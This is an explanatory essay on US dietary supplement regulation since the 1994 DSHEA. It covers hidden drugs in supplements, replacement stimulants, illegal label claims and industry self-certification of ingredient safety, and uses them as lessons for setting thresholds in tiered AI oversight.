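# What dietary supplement regulation teaches about thresholds for AI oversight

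## What is a lighter regulatory tier, and how does the US supplement category work?

A lighter regulatory tier is a legal category in which companies have fewer duties than companies selling similar products in a stricter category. Dietary supplements in the United States are one example. Pharmacies sell vitamin tablets, herbal capsules and protein powders alongside medicines, and people often buy them for similar reasons. But since Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA), companies have been able to sell most supplements without first proving to the government that they are safe or that they work, both of which the maker of a new medicine must prove.

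Many AI laws and proposals call for close oversight of a few models and light rules for the rest. Some draw the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others use the developer's size or a capability threshold, a level of measured ability (in biology or cyberattack, say) at which stricter safeguards are required. These lines are only a few years old, but the supplement line has existed for more than thirty. The number of products has grown about twenty-five-fold in that time, and the record is long enough to see how companies and regulators behave on either side of the line.

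### The parts of a two-tier system

The trigger threshold is the test that moves a product from the lighter tier to the stricter one. It can be a number (such as a dose), an official finding that an ingredient is dangerous, or a definition open to legal dispute.

Most trigger thresholds use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk the law is meant to address. A minimum driving age is a proxy for judgment. A clerk can check a birth date in seconds but can't check judgment, so the law uses age, even though this excludes some people with good judgment and admits some without it. Training compute is also a proxy, because the computation itself is not the risk.

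Regulatory arrangements also differ in who decides, and when. Under pre-market approval, a regulator must agree before a company may sell a product. Under post-market enforcement, the regulator acts only once the product is on sale, and usually has to prove that something is wrong with it. Under self-certification, the company itself decides and declares that its product meets the rules or belongs in the lighter tier. These arrangements differ most when little is known about a product, because pre-market approval keeps it off the market while post-market enforcement allows it to be sold.

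A lighter regulatory tier makes sense because close oversight takes money and staff, which are better spent where buyers cannot protect themselves. In *Dietary Suspects*, Traver explains that food and drug rules differ because a shopper can tell that produce has rotted, but poison in a bottle of Tylenol is much harder to detect. Supplements fit this reasoning badly because they are legally food, yet it is about as hard for a buyer to see what is in them as in any other pill.

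Tiers can fail in several ways that need different repairs. Misclassification means that a product which belongs in the stricter tier is sold in the lighter one, such as an "herbal" capsule with a hidden prescription drug inside. Whoever added the drug has broken the law, and the repair is to find them. Avoidance means that a company shapes its product, or itself, to stay below the threshold, perhaps by rewording a label. This is often legal, in which case a regulator who objects has to change the test. Drift means that products change while the legal line stays where it was, and it can happen without bad faith from anyone. A rule that legislators wrote with vitamin C in mind ends up covering substances most of them had never heard of.

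A threshold can also cover too many products. Harmless products must then meet requirements meant for dangerous ones, and some never reach the market. This error is hard to notice because a product that never launches produces no injury reports and usually no angry customers. Supplement customers did get angry, which did much to bring about the lighter tier.

### From vitamin limits to the 1994 Act

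Before 1994 American law had no separate category for supplements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees both food and medicines, treated them as food, as drugs or occasionally as both. *Deregulation and the Administrative Role* (Gilhooley, 2001) explains what depended on the classification. A seller who claimed that a product treated or prevented a disease was selling a drug and needed the FDA's approval. From 1938 this also applied to claims that a product affected the structure or function of the body. Congress added this rule to cover slimming products, because obesity did not then count as a disease. Food was exempt from the rule, since all food affects the body, but the courts read the exemption narrowly. A seller could promote calcium for strong bones, but needed drug approval to promise weight loss by blocking the absorption of starch.

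The FDA's early attempts to control supplements focused on dose. Senator Orrin Hatch, DSHEA's chief sponsor, recounted this history in a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *To Amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1994). Hatch was not neutral (the same speech accuses the FDA of lying to Congress), but his account of the 1970s broadly agrees with Wang (2002), in *Dietary Supplements*. In 1962 the FDA published minimum and maximum levels for supplements, then withdrew them after public protest. A later proposal would have classified any vitamin above 150 percent of the recommended daily allowance as an over-the-counter drug. In 1973 the agency drew up rules that set a maximum potency for each nutrient and treated anything stronger as an unapproved drug.

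That was a very simple numerical trigger threshold. Like many simple thresholds, it ignored a relevant difference, because vitamins vary in how many times the daily allowance people can safely take. It also affected people who deliberately took large doses and did not think of them as drugs. A federal appeals court held that the FDA could limit doses but that a high dose alone did not make a vitamin a drug. Congress went further with the Proxmire amendment, which the U.S. Code dates to April 22, 1976. The amendment barred the FDA from classing a vitamin or mineral as a drug merely because of its potency, or because a maker had combined nutrients in a way the agency thought irrational.

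Once the FDA could no longer use dose as a test, it turned to the rules on food additives, under which a company needs approval for an added ingredient unless experts generally recognize it as safe. These rules appealed to the agency because they put the burden of proof on the company. But a supplement with one ingredient does not obviously have anything added to it. The FDA argued that black currant oil became an additive when a maker put it in a gelatin capsule. Two appeals courts rejected this argument in 1993. One of them compared it to *Alice in Wonderland* and said the agency had not shown the oil to be unsafe in any way.

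In late 1989, doctors in New Mexico linked an outbreak of crippling muscle pain and abnormal blood counts to L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people took for depression and other problems. *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990) counted 1,531 cases and 27 deaths by July 10, 1990, and later counts put the deaths at 36 or 38. According to *Contaminants in L-tryptophan associated with eosinophilia myalgia syndrome* (1993), investigators traced the product that most patients had taken to one Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, and the likely cause was one or more trace contaminants.

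This finding was awkward for both sides of the debate that followed. Supplements could clearly be unsafe. But if one company's contaminants caused the harm, cleaner manufacturing would have helped the patients more than a ruling on whether L-tryptophan was a food or a drug, except to the extent that drug status brings stricter factory rules.

An FDA task force under Commissioner David Kessler concluded that L-tryptophan was an unapproved food additive and, because its marketing included phrases like "nature's tranquilizer", also an unapproved drug. In June 1993 the agency published a notice that raised similar questions about other amino acids and herbs. Gilhooley thinks the task force may have meant to act only against serious frauds and hazards, and that the FDA might have avoided trouble by committing more firmly to what it would not do. The industry interpreted the FDA's plans as broadly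 as possible and told the public that the government was going to take away people's vitamins. On a national "blackout day" retailers draped black crepe over every product that might disappear from sale. Wang describes the letter-writing campaign that followed as a grassroots effort that the industry largely organized.

The bill had lobbying behind it, but its supporters also had a case. Their best example of the harm excess caution can do was folic acid. By September 1992 federal health bodies were recommending that all women of childbearing age get enough of it to prevent birth defects, but the FDA did not propose to allow that claim on supplement labels until October 1993. Hatch told the Senate that until the FDA approved the claim, any manufacturer who passed on the government's own advice was breaking the law. In *Statement on Signing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of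 1994*, Clinton (1994) made the same complaint more gently, saying that agencies charged with protecting consumers had ended up limiting the information people needed to make healthful choices. Congress recorded in its findings that almost half of all Americans regularly took supplements, that safety problems were "relatively rare", and that the government should not put unreasonable barriers in the way of safe products.

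Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted a compromise, warned that many thought Hatch's definition was too broad and that it would let in products that other countries treated as prescription drugs. The bill still had 66 Senate cosponsors, and a Democratic-controlled Congress passed it. Some backers had wanted to let sellers make outright disease claims if they had some evidence. Congress refused, but it did declare the FDA's June 1993 notice "null and void" for supplements.

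### How the category works

Under DSHEA, a dietary supplement is a product, other than tobacco, that is meant to supplement the diet and contains at least one "dietary ingredient". Dietary ingredients include vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids, any other "dietary substance" that increases total intake, and any concentrate, metabolite, constituent, extract or combination of these. The last item makes the category much broader, because a single compound isolated from a plant can qualify. The product must be swallowed, which excludes creams and inhalers, and it must be labeled as a dietary supplement. It may not be presented as a conventional food or a whole meal. Gilhooley points out that a supplement no longer needs nutritional value, which was the old test for food-like claims. Congress classed supplements as food for most purposes and exempted their dietary ingredients from the food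 additive rules, which ended arguments over whether an oil sold in a gelatin capsule was a food additive.

A company cannot sell a substance as a supplement if it is already an approved drug, or if substantial clinical trials of it as a drug are publicly under way, unless someone sold it as a supplement or food first. The government can make exceptions by regulation.

To take a supplement off the market as unsafe, the FDA can argue that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" at the dose the label suggests, or under ordinary use if the label suggests none. The government must prove every element of its case, and the court decides without deferring to the agency's judgment. Before referring such a case to government lawyers, the FDA must give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to respond. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can personally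 invoke a faster power against an "imminent hazard", and a formal proceeding must follow promptly.

For an ingredient that was on the market before the Act, a lack of evidence favors the seller. The Natural Products Association's *FDA oversight of dietary supplements*, a trade group's defense of the system, describes these older ingredients as presumed safe because of their history of use, and says the FDA can still remove any that prove hazardous. Long use is a reasonable proxy for safety, but it reveals quick and obvious harms better than slow ones or ones that look like ordinary illness. The case of ephedra, a dangerous weight-loss herb discussed later, shows how this burden of proof worked in practice.

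**What a seller may claim.** DSHEA in effect split the old drug definition. Disease claims remained drug claims, but supplement sellers could now make claims about the structure or function of the body, the phrase from 1938, without approval. The standard example of a structure/function claim is "Calcium builds strong bones". The company must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading, but it need not show that evidence to anyone beforehand. It must notify the FDA within 30 days after the product first goes on sale with the claim, so the agency may well receive the notice after customers already have the product. The label must state in bold type that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure ...".

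The trouble is that most diseases are disturbances of some structure or function, so a skilled writer can describe almost any treatment in permitted words. The FDA tried to draw the boundary in a rule of January 2000, after more than 235,000 comments, most of which asked it to allow more. Gilhooley, who sat on the federal commission that DSHEA created to study supplement labels, goes through the results:

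| A seller may say that a product | The same words turn it into a drug if it |
|---|---|
| helps maintain cardiovascular function | lowers cholesterol |
| relieves occasional sleeplessness | relieves nasal congestion |
| supports the immune function | is an antiviral |
| improves absentmindedness | is an "Herbal Prozac" |

The FDA had a reason for each of these rulings. For instance, congestion is a characteristic symptom of colds and hay fever, while absentmindedness occurs with many conditions and isn't characteristic of any of them. But an ordinary shopper may not notice the difference. Gilhooley had asked the FDA to keep permitted claims "dietary" in some meaningful sense, closer to the lift from a cup of coffee, but the agency declined.

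**New ingredients.** A new dietary ingredient is one that was not marketed in the United States before October 15, 1994. At least 75 days before first selling one, a company must send the FDA the information from which it concluded that the ingredient "will reasonably be expected to be safe". No notice is required if the ingredient is already in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form. The FDA's legal position is somewhat stronger than with older ingredients, since it can act when there is too little information to give reasonable assurance of safety, without showing that anyone is at risk. But the Act does not require the agency to approve the product. In practice, much has depended on what companies put in these notices and on how many found a way to avoid sending one. The FDA was still settling what the notices should contain in October 2026, when it issued final guidance on how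 to show identity and safety, as Daniells (2026) reported in *NDI notifications*.

**Manufacturing.** DSHEA gave the FDA power to write manufacturing rules for supplements, modeled on those for food rather than drugs. The FDA issued the rules in 2007, and *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology* gives June 2010 as the date from which every maker had to comply. They cover the identity, purity, strength and composition of supplements. Of all the parts of the system, these rules bear most directly on what went wrong with L-tryptophan, and they took full effect more than twenty years after the poisonings.

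The FDA cannot keep a complete list of the supplements on sale, according to its *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, which refers consumers to the manufacturer. A 2002 law requires factories and warehouses that handle supplements to register with the agency, but the products themselves do not have to be registered. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Dietary supplements* (2017) notes that a company need not tell the agency about a new product unless it contains a new ingredient or carries a structure/function claim. Cara Welch, as head of the FDA's supplement office, said in an FDA podcast that most products can lawfully come to market "without FDA even knowing".

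As a result, nobody is sure how many products the category contains. Congress found about 4,000 in 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014) put the number at approximately 55,000 in 2009. More recent figures include 85,685 (Traver, from a federal database of labels) and over 125,000 (*Dietary supplements in integrative oncology*). In the podcast with Welch, the host says "as many as 100,000" and Welch later says "over 100,000". The uncertainty is older than DSHEA. When the FDA gave Congress a list of 528 suspect supplements in 1993, Hatch complained that 34 of them did not exist and that the agency had attributed 142 to the wrong companies. Hatch took this as proof of the FDA's carelessness, but it could equally have been an argument for a register, which the Act did not create.

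Attempts to add a mandatory listing requirement continue. Senator Durbin introduced the U.S. Senate's *Dietary Supplement Listing Act* (2026) in January 2026, and a House version followed in April, according to the Office of Congresswoman Maxine Dexter's *Dexter Introduces Bill to Bring Transparency to Multi-Billion Dollar Supplement Industry* (2026). Part of the industry supports the legislation. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's *New Supplement Registry Legislation Signals Bicameral Interest* argues that poor visibility has let bad actors exploit the market and damage responsible companies' reputations. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, still expected mandatory listing to be contentious.

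Stern (2026) reported in *‘Not prescription drugs’* that when the American College of Physicians proposed pre-market approval for supplements in July 2026, the leading trade associations, including the Council for Responsible Nutrition, rejected it. Sherman (2026) found in *Mid-year 2026* that activity in Washington and the states was accumulating, but that no single event had fundamentally altered the rules. The structure set in 1994 therefore remains essentially in place.

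### One plant extract, two routes to market

Suppose a company has an extract from the leaves of a shrub, in a capsule, and some laboratory evidence that it lowers cholesterol.

The company could put "Lowers cholesterol" on the label, but the FDA lists that as a disease claim, so the capsule would become a drug. The company would then need the FDA's authorization before giving it to people in trials. It would have to show, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that the extract is safe and does lower cholesterol, and it couldn't sell the capsule until the agency's reviewers had approved it. This takes years, and a company selling the leaf of a common shrub has no patent to keep competitors from using its results. It might reasonably decide not to start, even if the extract works.

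Or the company could change the label. For cholesterol the FDA accepts a claim that a product "helps to maintain cholesterol levels that are already within the normal range". With those words the same capsule can be a supplement, and the route goes like this:

1. The company checks that the extract is a dietary ingredient. It is, since the list includes extracts of botanicals.
2. It checks the date. If firms were selling the ingredient in the United States before October 15, 1994, no safety notice is due. If not, and if people do not already eat the leaf in chemically unaltered form, the company sends the FDA its safety information and waits 75 days.
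3. It registers its factory and follows the manufacturing rules.
4. It puts its evidence for the claim in a file and prints the disclaimer on the label.
5. It starts selling.
6. Within 30 days of the first sale it tells the FDA about the claim.

From then on, the company must send the FDA any reports of serious harm it receives. If the FDA comes to believe the extract is dangerous, the FDA has to prove it.

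The two routes differ only in the use that the company claims for its product. The capsule is the same, and the buyer may well be too, since people who look for the word "cholesterol" on a bottle tend to be concerned about their own. In principle, the company cannot get around the rules by hinting at a disease claim, because the FDA counts implied claims as well as explicit ones and also looks at advertising when it judges intended use. But DSHEA does allow a shop to display a complete reprint of an article about the shrub and cholesterol, as long as the article is not false or misleading, promotes no brand, forms part of a balanced presentation and is physically separate from the capsules. The government also has the burden of proving that an article is misleading.

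Regulating supplements by their claims makes sense for one kind of harm. The FDA says it worries that disease claims will lead sick people to take a supplement in place of a treatment that works, and the wording of the label greatly affects whether they do. But an extract that slowly damages the liver will do so whatever its label says. A threshold based on claims therefore tracks the risk of deception fairly well but hardly tracks the risk of poisoning. To control the risk of poisoning, DSHEA relies on the company's own judgment, the manufacturing rules and whatever the FDA can prove afterwards.

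The order of events matters as well as intended use, because of the exclusion for substances that were drugs first. If the company begins substantial clinical trials of its extract as a drug, and the trials become public before anyone has sold the extract as a supplement or a food, it loses the supplement route unless the government makes an exception. If it sells the capsules first and runs the trials later, it can keep both routes open. A company that wants to test whether its extract treats disease, but still have a product to sell if the trials fail, is therefore better off selling the extract before the trials begin.

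## How have drugs been sold as supplements?

The crudest method is to put a prescription drug in the capsule and leave it off the label. This is illegal, but drugs are easy to hide among supplements because a new bottle of "herbal" capsules may go unnoticed. Other sellers list a synthetic stimulant on the label and call it a plant extract, or sell an ordinary herb with a promise to cure cancer. All of these products belong in the stricter tier.

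### Hidden prescription drugs

The FDA keeps a public database of tainted products sold as supplements. In *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018) analyzed its entries from 2007 through 2016. They counted warnings about the same product as one entry if the warnings were less than six months apart, because the FDA often warns the public weeks before the company recalls a product. That left 776 entries covering 746 distinct products.

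| Sold for | Entries | Most common hidden drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual enhancement | 353 (45.5%) | Sildenafil (the drug in Viagra) or a close chemical relative, in 287 |
| Weight loss | 317 (40.9%) | Sibutramine, in 269 |
| Muscle building | 92 (11.9%) | Anabolic steroids or similar substances, in 82 |
| Other uses, mainly joint and muscle pain | 14 (1.8%) | Diclofenac, a prescription painkiller, in 7 |

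Sibutramine is a diet drug that left the US market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart. Labels declared a drug in only 19 of the 776 cases, and all 19 were muscle-building products.

Dirty equipment is unlikely to explain the drugs found in these supplements. A fifth of the products contained more than one drug, and two products contained six drugs. Six weight-loss products combined sibutramine, which can raise blood pressure, with sildenafil, which lowers it. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the makers may have meant each drug to offset the other. The people most at risk are those with a medical reason to avoid a drug. Sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in men who take nitrates. A man whose doctor has ruled out Viagra for that reason may well turn to an "all-natural" capsule and get the same drug without the warning.

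Companies recalled the product in fewer than half of the cases (360). In another 342 the FDA only issued a public notice, and by 2015 and 2016 these notices made up more than 80 percent of the total. One likely reason is that the agency often had no company to ask for a recall. From 2012 to 2016 its warnings named no company for 306 of 443 products.

The pattern has changed little since. In September 2026, a Florida company recalled X10, an enhancement product containing undeclared sildenafil and tadalafil (the drug in Cialis), according to the FDA's *A&P Creations LLC Issues Nationwide Recall of X10 Natural Enhancement Supplement* (2026). *Two sexual enhancement supplements sold at Walmart and Amazon recalled* (Miller, 2026) includes X10, so shoppers could find it through a major retailer. The FDA's *Tonight We Ride, LLC Issues Voluntary Recall of Ultimate Forza Male Supplement* (2026) announced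 another recall in October. Ultimate Forza contained both drugs plus dapoxetine, an antidepressant that the FDA had never approved and that Tucker and colleagues had found in 14 enhancement products.

Weight-loss supplements have also contained hidden drugs. Young (2026) reported in *The troubling backstories of hidden weight-loss ingredients* that the FDA had issued seven alerts about them between June and late September, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. One product contained DNP, a chemical sold as a fat burner nearly a century ago that blinded some users and killed others. Another, Detoxi Slim, contained sibutramine, and the FDA had flagged it for the same drug in 2019.

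### What happens after a recall

Pieter Cohen, a physician at Harvard Medical School, has spent years buying supplements that the FDA has already acted against and sending them to a laboratory. For a 2014 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, his team started with 274 products that companies had recalled between January 2009 and December 2012 because of hidden drugs. In July and August 2013, the team found 27 of them still on sale, and 18 of those still contained a drug.

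Each side has presented these numbers in the way that best supports its case. *Dangerous Dietary Supplements Return to Store Shelves* (2014) gave the result as roughly two-thirds, which is correct for the 27 products that Cohen's team tested but would be badly wrong for the 274 recalls. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's *CRN Decries JAMA for Exaggerating Extent of Findings in New Study* (2014) instead divided 18 by 274 and concluded that recalls had a success rate of more than 93 percent.

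The trade association chose the better denominator for judging recalls, but its figure is too generous because it counts every product that the researchers could not find as a success. Some of those products may have been renamed. Cohen counted only products in identical packaging, although many return with new labels or names, so 18 is best read as a minimum. Some sellers evidently keep the brand and change the drug. Tucker and colleagues found 28 products in the FDA's records that the agency had caught more than once, at least six months apart, and in 19 of them the later test found a drug that the earlier one had not.

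### The stimulants that followed ephedra

Hiding a drug in a supplement is clearly fraud. Sellers of stimulants have often been more open about what their products contain, so the FDA has had to argue about what counts as a dietary ingredient.

The FDA banned the stimulant herb ephedra in 2004. One replacement was 1,3-dimethylamylamine (DMAA), a nasal decongestant introduced in 1948 and withdrawn by its manufacturer in 1983. *Analytical Challenges and Metrological Approaches to Ensuring Dietary Supplement Quality* describes its return in 2006 as "Geranamine", supposedly an extract of geranium, though there is no conclusive evidence that any plant makes it. The supposed source mattered because a plant extract can qualify as a dietary ingredient. In 2013 the FDA declared that DMAA was not a dietary ingredient and sent warning letters to manufacturers. By then it had received more than 100 reports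 of illness, including six deaths, according to *Surveillance of the armed forces as a sentinel system*. These reports do not prove that DMAA caused each illness or death.

Other stimulants were available to replace DMAA. Several are chemically very similar to it. The terms "butyl", "amyl" and "hexyl" in the chemical names refer to chains of four, five and six carbon atoms.

| Stimulant | Relation to DMAA | What happened |
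|---|---|---|
| DMBA (1,3-dimethylbutylamine) | One carbon shorter | The FDA warned consumers about it between 2013 and 2016 |
| BMPEA | A different stimulant | FDA warning letters in 2015 |
| Methylsynephrine (oxilofrine) | A European heart stimulant from the 1930s | FDA warning letters in 2016 |
| DMHA (octodrine) | One carbon longer | FDA warning letters in 2019 |
| 1,4-DMAA | The same atoms, with one group attached a place further along | Cohen's colleagues were still finding it in 2025 |

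*Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements* (Amidžić, Banović Fuentes and colleagues, 2023) also describes supplement makers switching from DMAA to DMHA.

When the FDA names one stimulant in a warning, sellers turn to another, because customers still want the effect and a slightly altered molecule has a new name that no warning mentions. The FDA then has to start again. Cara Welch of the FDA's supplement office told Long (2022), in *Research: Stimulants remain in supplements years after FDA warning letters*, that determining how the law classifies such a product can require a case-by-case analysis. The FDA's position is that none of these stimulants meets the general definition of a dietary ingredient, but it has mostly applied that definition one chemical at a time.

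To test the effect of this approach, Cohen's team compared 12 supplements bought in 2014 with the same products bought in 2017, after FDA notices about four stimulants. *Study Finds Stimulants in Supplements After FDA Action* (Mezher, 2018) reports that fewer products contained DMAA, BMPEA or oxilofrine in 2017, but nine of the 12 still contained at least one of the four stimulants. DMBA appeared only in the later samples. This fits the idea that makers replaced one stimulant with another, but 12 products with one sample of each cannot show that the FDA's notices caused the change. The makers might have switched anyway, for price or novelty.

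There is also evidence that a ban can work against the substance it names. Tucker and colleagues found ephedrine, the main stimulant in ephedra, in only two of the 317 weight-loss products, one in 2010 and one in 2012. But while people had used ephedra long enough for its dangers to become fairly clear, no country has ever approved 1,4-DMAA, a replacement, as a medicine. A ban on a known hazard can therefore leave buyers with a less familiar one, at a dose nobody has studied.

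By 2021 some makers were mixing replacement stimulants. Cohen and colleagues tested 35 samples from 17 brands that listed deterenol, a stimulant linked to reports of chest pain and cardiac arrest. *Prohibited Stimulants Found in Sports and Weight-Loss Supplements* (Goldhaber, 2021) reports that they found nine prohibited stimulants in eight different combinations.

In 2022 the team followed up 31 products that had drawn FDA warning letters over BMPEA, methylsynephrine or DMHA. Long reports that the makers had recalled only one. Nine were still for sale online, an average of six years after the letters, and five of those contained a prohibited ingredient. One product, whose maker had received a letter about BMPEA in 2015, now contained methylsynephrine, DMHA and 1,4-DMAA. Another product supplied 145.5 milligrams of DMHA per serving, more than four times the largest dose in a German medicine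 that had included it.

Four of the nine labels listed a prohibited ingredient, so anyone could identify those products by reading the label, without chemical testing. Cohen has therefore proposed that the FDA list every product before sale and refuse any whose label declares a prohibited ingredient. This would be much weaker than pre-market approval, because the agency would not judge safety or effectiveness. It would also do nothing about ingredients that the maker leaves off the label.

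Some supplements have also lacked the ingredients on their labels. Cohen, Avula and colleagues (2023), in *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties*, tested 57 sports supplements that listed one of five plant ingredients promoted since the ephedra ban. Seven (12 percent) contained a prohibited drug, and 23 (40 percent) contained no detectable amount of the listed ingredient. None of the 13 products that listed *Rauwolfia vomitoria*, an African shrub, contained it, but four contained a prohibited drug. Only six of the 57 products had an amount within 10 percent of the one on the label, though 18 of the labels gave no amount to check.

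Cohen next studied an extract of the orchid *Eria jarensis* that sports brands sell as a stimulant. According to NutraIngredients' *Analysis raises concerns about quality and potential health risks* (2025), four of 12 products contained a stimulant not listed on the label, and in two of those four it was 1,4-DMAA.

### Illegal claims

A product can also count as a drug because of its label alone. The best evidence on illegal disease claims comes from the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. For *Dietary Supplements: Structure/Function Claims Fail To Meet Federal Requirements* (2012), investigators bought 127 products for weight loss or immune support, 67 from shops in five cities and 60 online. They chose products that made structure/function claims, without seeking out violations.

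Prohibited disease claims appeared on 26 of the 127 products, or 20 percent. One claim was for "a cure for every ailment". Others were for treating HIV, herpes or influenza, reducing cholesterol or preventing diabetes. Nine products lacked the required disclaimer.

The investigators then asked the makers of 119 products for the evidence behind their claims. They received 1,624 documents covering 72 products, including a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper. About a third of the documents were human studies, and none of those met all four of the FDA's recommendations on relevance, completeness, quality and meaning. Only 2 percent tested the actual product. For example, one company supported a claim about green tea extract with a study of people drinking brewed green tea.

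The review shows that self-certification was a weak check. The FDA cannot require companies to hand over their evidence, and its staff could not search the filed notices of claims by product name. They could find notices for only 21 of the 127 products, and 11 of those notices contained claims that did not match the label. The findings do not show that the claims were false, because the investigators did not assess the science itself and the FDA's recommendations are not binding. Companies also did not have to respond, so those that stayed silent may have had better evidence or none.

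### How common is it?

The industry replied to the Inspector General much as it had replied to Cohen. In Nutraceuticals World's *Structure/Function Claims Fail to Meet Federal Requirements* (2012), the Natural Products Association pointed out that the investigators had examined 127 of an estimated 29,000 products and had themselves said their results did not generalize. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, quoted in Nutritional Outlook's *CRN Responds to Dietary Supplement Reports from Health and Human Services*, said the large majority of companies were meeting their obligations.

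The first objection is correct. Nobody has the data to support the second claim, and the findings it responds to have the same weakness. Even the figure of 29,000 is doubtful, since the Congressional Research Service's figure for three years earlier was almost twice as high.

The FDA's warnings are not a reliable measure of how many supplements contain drugs. Science News' *Hundreds of dietary supplements are tainted with potentially harmful drugs* puts the market at more than 85,000 products, and 746 tainted products would be less than 1 percent of that. But using that figure as a rate assumes that the FDA tested everything and found every drug, and it divides ten years of warnings by the number of products on sale at one time. Tucker and colleagues note that nobody outside the agency knows how many products it tests each year, and that its tests reveal only the drugs it looks for. The FDA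 also searches where it expects to find trouble. Between 2014 and 2016, at least 221 of its 303 cases came from online sampling or international mail.

The yearly totals are also a poor measure of trends. Of the 92 muscle-building products, 89 entered the database in 2009 and 2010, most of them because a single recall named 66. Hardly any appeared afterwards, but that drop is weak evidence that bodybuilding supplements became free of drugs. Similarly, the seven alerts of summer 2026 may reflect more testing rather than more sibutramine. *Adulteration of Brain Health (Cognitive, Mood, and Sleep Enhancement) Food Supplements* reports a later count of 1,967 products in the FDA's health fraud database from 2007 to 2023, but that is a different database that also covers other violations.

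Laboratory studies test a known number of products, but researchers choose suspicious ones, so the rates of 12 percent in Cohen's sports supplements and a third in the *Eria jarensis* products can't be applied to supplements such as vitamin D. A broader survey, described in *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements*, found adulteration in 94 of 634 products (14.8 percent) from 13 countries. According to the review, rates vary with the type of product and are often highest in those sold for weight loss, muscle or workouts. The FDA cited 49.1 percent of the 800 supplement facilities it inspected in fiscal 2025 for breaking manufacturing rules, according to ConsumerLab's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026), but a factory can break those rules through faulty paperwork or quality testing without putting a hidden drug in its products.

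The industry may be right that adulterated products are a small share of the market. But even 1 percent of 100,000 products would be 1,000, more than the FDA warned about in ten years.

The industry's stronger argument is that these products are already illegal. The Council for Responsible Nutrition calls them adulterated drugs, "regardless of how they were marketed", and says the FDA has ample power to remove them. On this view, the problem is enforcement, and a stricter tier would burden honest companies while criminals kept ignoring the law. Cohen partly agrees, and told Long that the FDA needed no new powers to act against the products in the 2022 study. Daniel Fabricant, who ran the FDA's supplement division before leading the Natural Products Association, blamed a lack of "willpower". But the Council for Responsible Nutrition also supported giving the FDA a new power to act against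 illicit substances that are neither lawful supplements nor clearly drugs.

The argument is largely right for a capsule with hidden Viagra in it, because no approval system stops someone who is willing to lie about the contents. But the design of the tier affects how hard enforcement is. Without a register, a shop has nothing to check a new supplement against, and the FDA has to find a bad product among tens of thousands before it can act. The trade press article *Laundry list of banned stimulant ingredients found in sports products* (NutraIngredients, 2021) compares the job to whacking moles. A legislature that chooses post-market enforcement makes oversight depend on the enforcement budget, and the record suggests that the FDA's has been too small or poorly used.

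Testing a random sample of supplements would settle much of the dispute about how many contain hidden drugs. Suppose a laboratory tested 1,000 products drawn at random and found hidden drugs in ten. The best estimate would be 1 percent, and the true rate would probably lie between about 0.5 and 2 percent. Most of the risk seems to be in sexual enhancement, weight-loss and sports products, so a better survey would test more of those, then weight the results by each category's share of sales. Repeating the survey every few years would show whether adulteration was rising or the FDA was just looking harder.

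The Inspector General's investigators could not draw a random sample because there was no register of supplements. Mandatory listing would help investigators sample lawful products, but a seller of supplements with hidden sibutramine might not list them. The survey would also need to include products bought from shops and online marketplaces.

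## How did companies come to certify the safety of new ingredients themselves?

Companies have lawfully put new substances into food and supplements by deciding for themselves that the substances were safe, without telling the FDA. Congress wrote the exemption that allows this in 1958, with familiar ingredients in mind.

### An exemption for familiar ingredients

Under the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, a company needs the FDA's approval before it adds a new substance to food. The company files a petition with its evidence. If the FDA finds a reasonable certainty that the substance will do no harm, it issues a regulation setting out the permitted uses. This process made little sense for familiar ingredients such as vinegar, so Congress exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for its intended use.

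GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, explains that a substance can qualify for the exemption if people commonly ate it before 1958 or if scientific studies have shown it to be safe. The first route covers a fixed set of ingredients. The second is open to any substance, including a compound invented last year, as long as the evidence is public and experts generally accept it. EDF's *Exposed*, from the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, argues that Congress never intended the exemption to apply to new chemicals. That may be true, but the exemption's wording allowed new chemicals from the start.

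The FDA published a list of GRAS substances in 1959 and conceded that a complete list would be "impracticable". In the late 1960s, new evidence cast doubt on cyclamates, a group of sweeteners that the agency had treated as GRAS. The President ordered a review of GRAS substances, which ran until 1982. For substances outside the review, the FDA created a petition process in 1972. It published each petition, invited comments, reviewed the safety evidence itself and issued a rule explaining its decision. But petitions were voluntary, and a company that did not want to wait could rely on its own judgment.

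In 1997 the FDA said that this process took too many resources and proposed a simpler one. A company could send the agency a notice explaining why it considered a substance GRAS. The FDA would reply that it had no questions or that the notice gave an insufficient basis for the conclusion, or it would stop its evaluation if the company asked. The agency began using this system immediately but did not finalize the rule until August 2016. Companies were never required to submit a notice. A federal court upheld the FDA's approach in 2021. Pomeranz, one of the researchers quoted in CHLPI's *How a Legal Loophole Allows Unsafe Ingredients in U.S. Foods*, points out that the court found only that the practice was not unlawful, not that it kept food safe.

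The FDA had a reasonable argument for the change. Companies could already skip the petition process, and a simpler notice might at least persuade more of them to tell the agency what they were doing. Companies had filed 1,309 notices by March 2025, according to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis published with a new proposal in 2026. Of the 1,215 that the agency had finished with, it had no questions about 961, found 23 inadequate, and stopped reviewing 231 at the company's request. A company might have an innocent reason for asking, such as needing another study. But because notice was voluntary, withdrawing one did not oblige the company to stop selling the substance.

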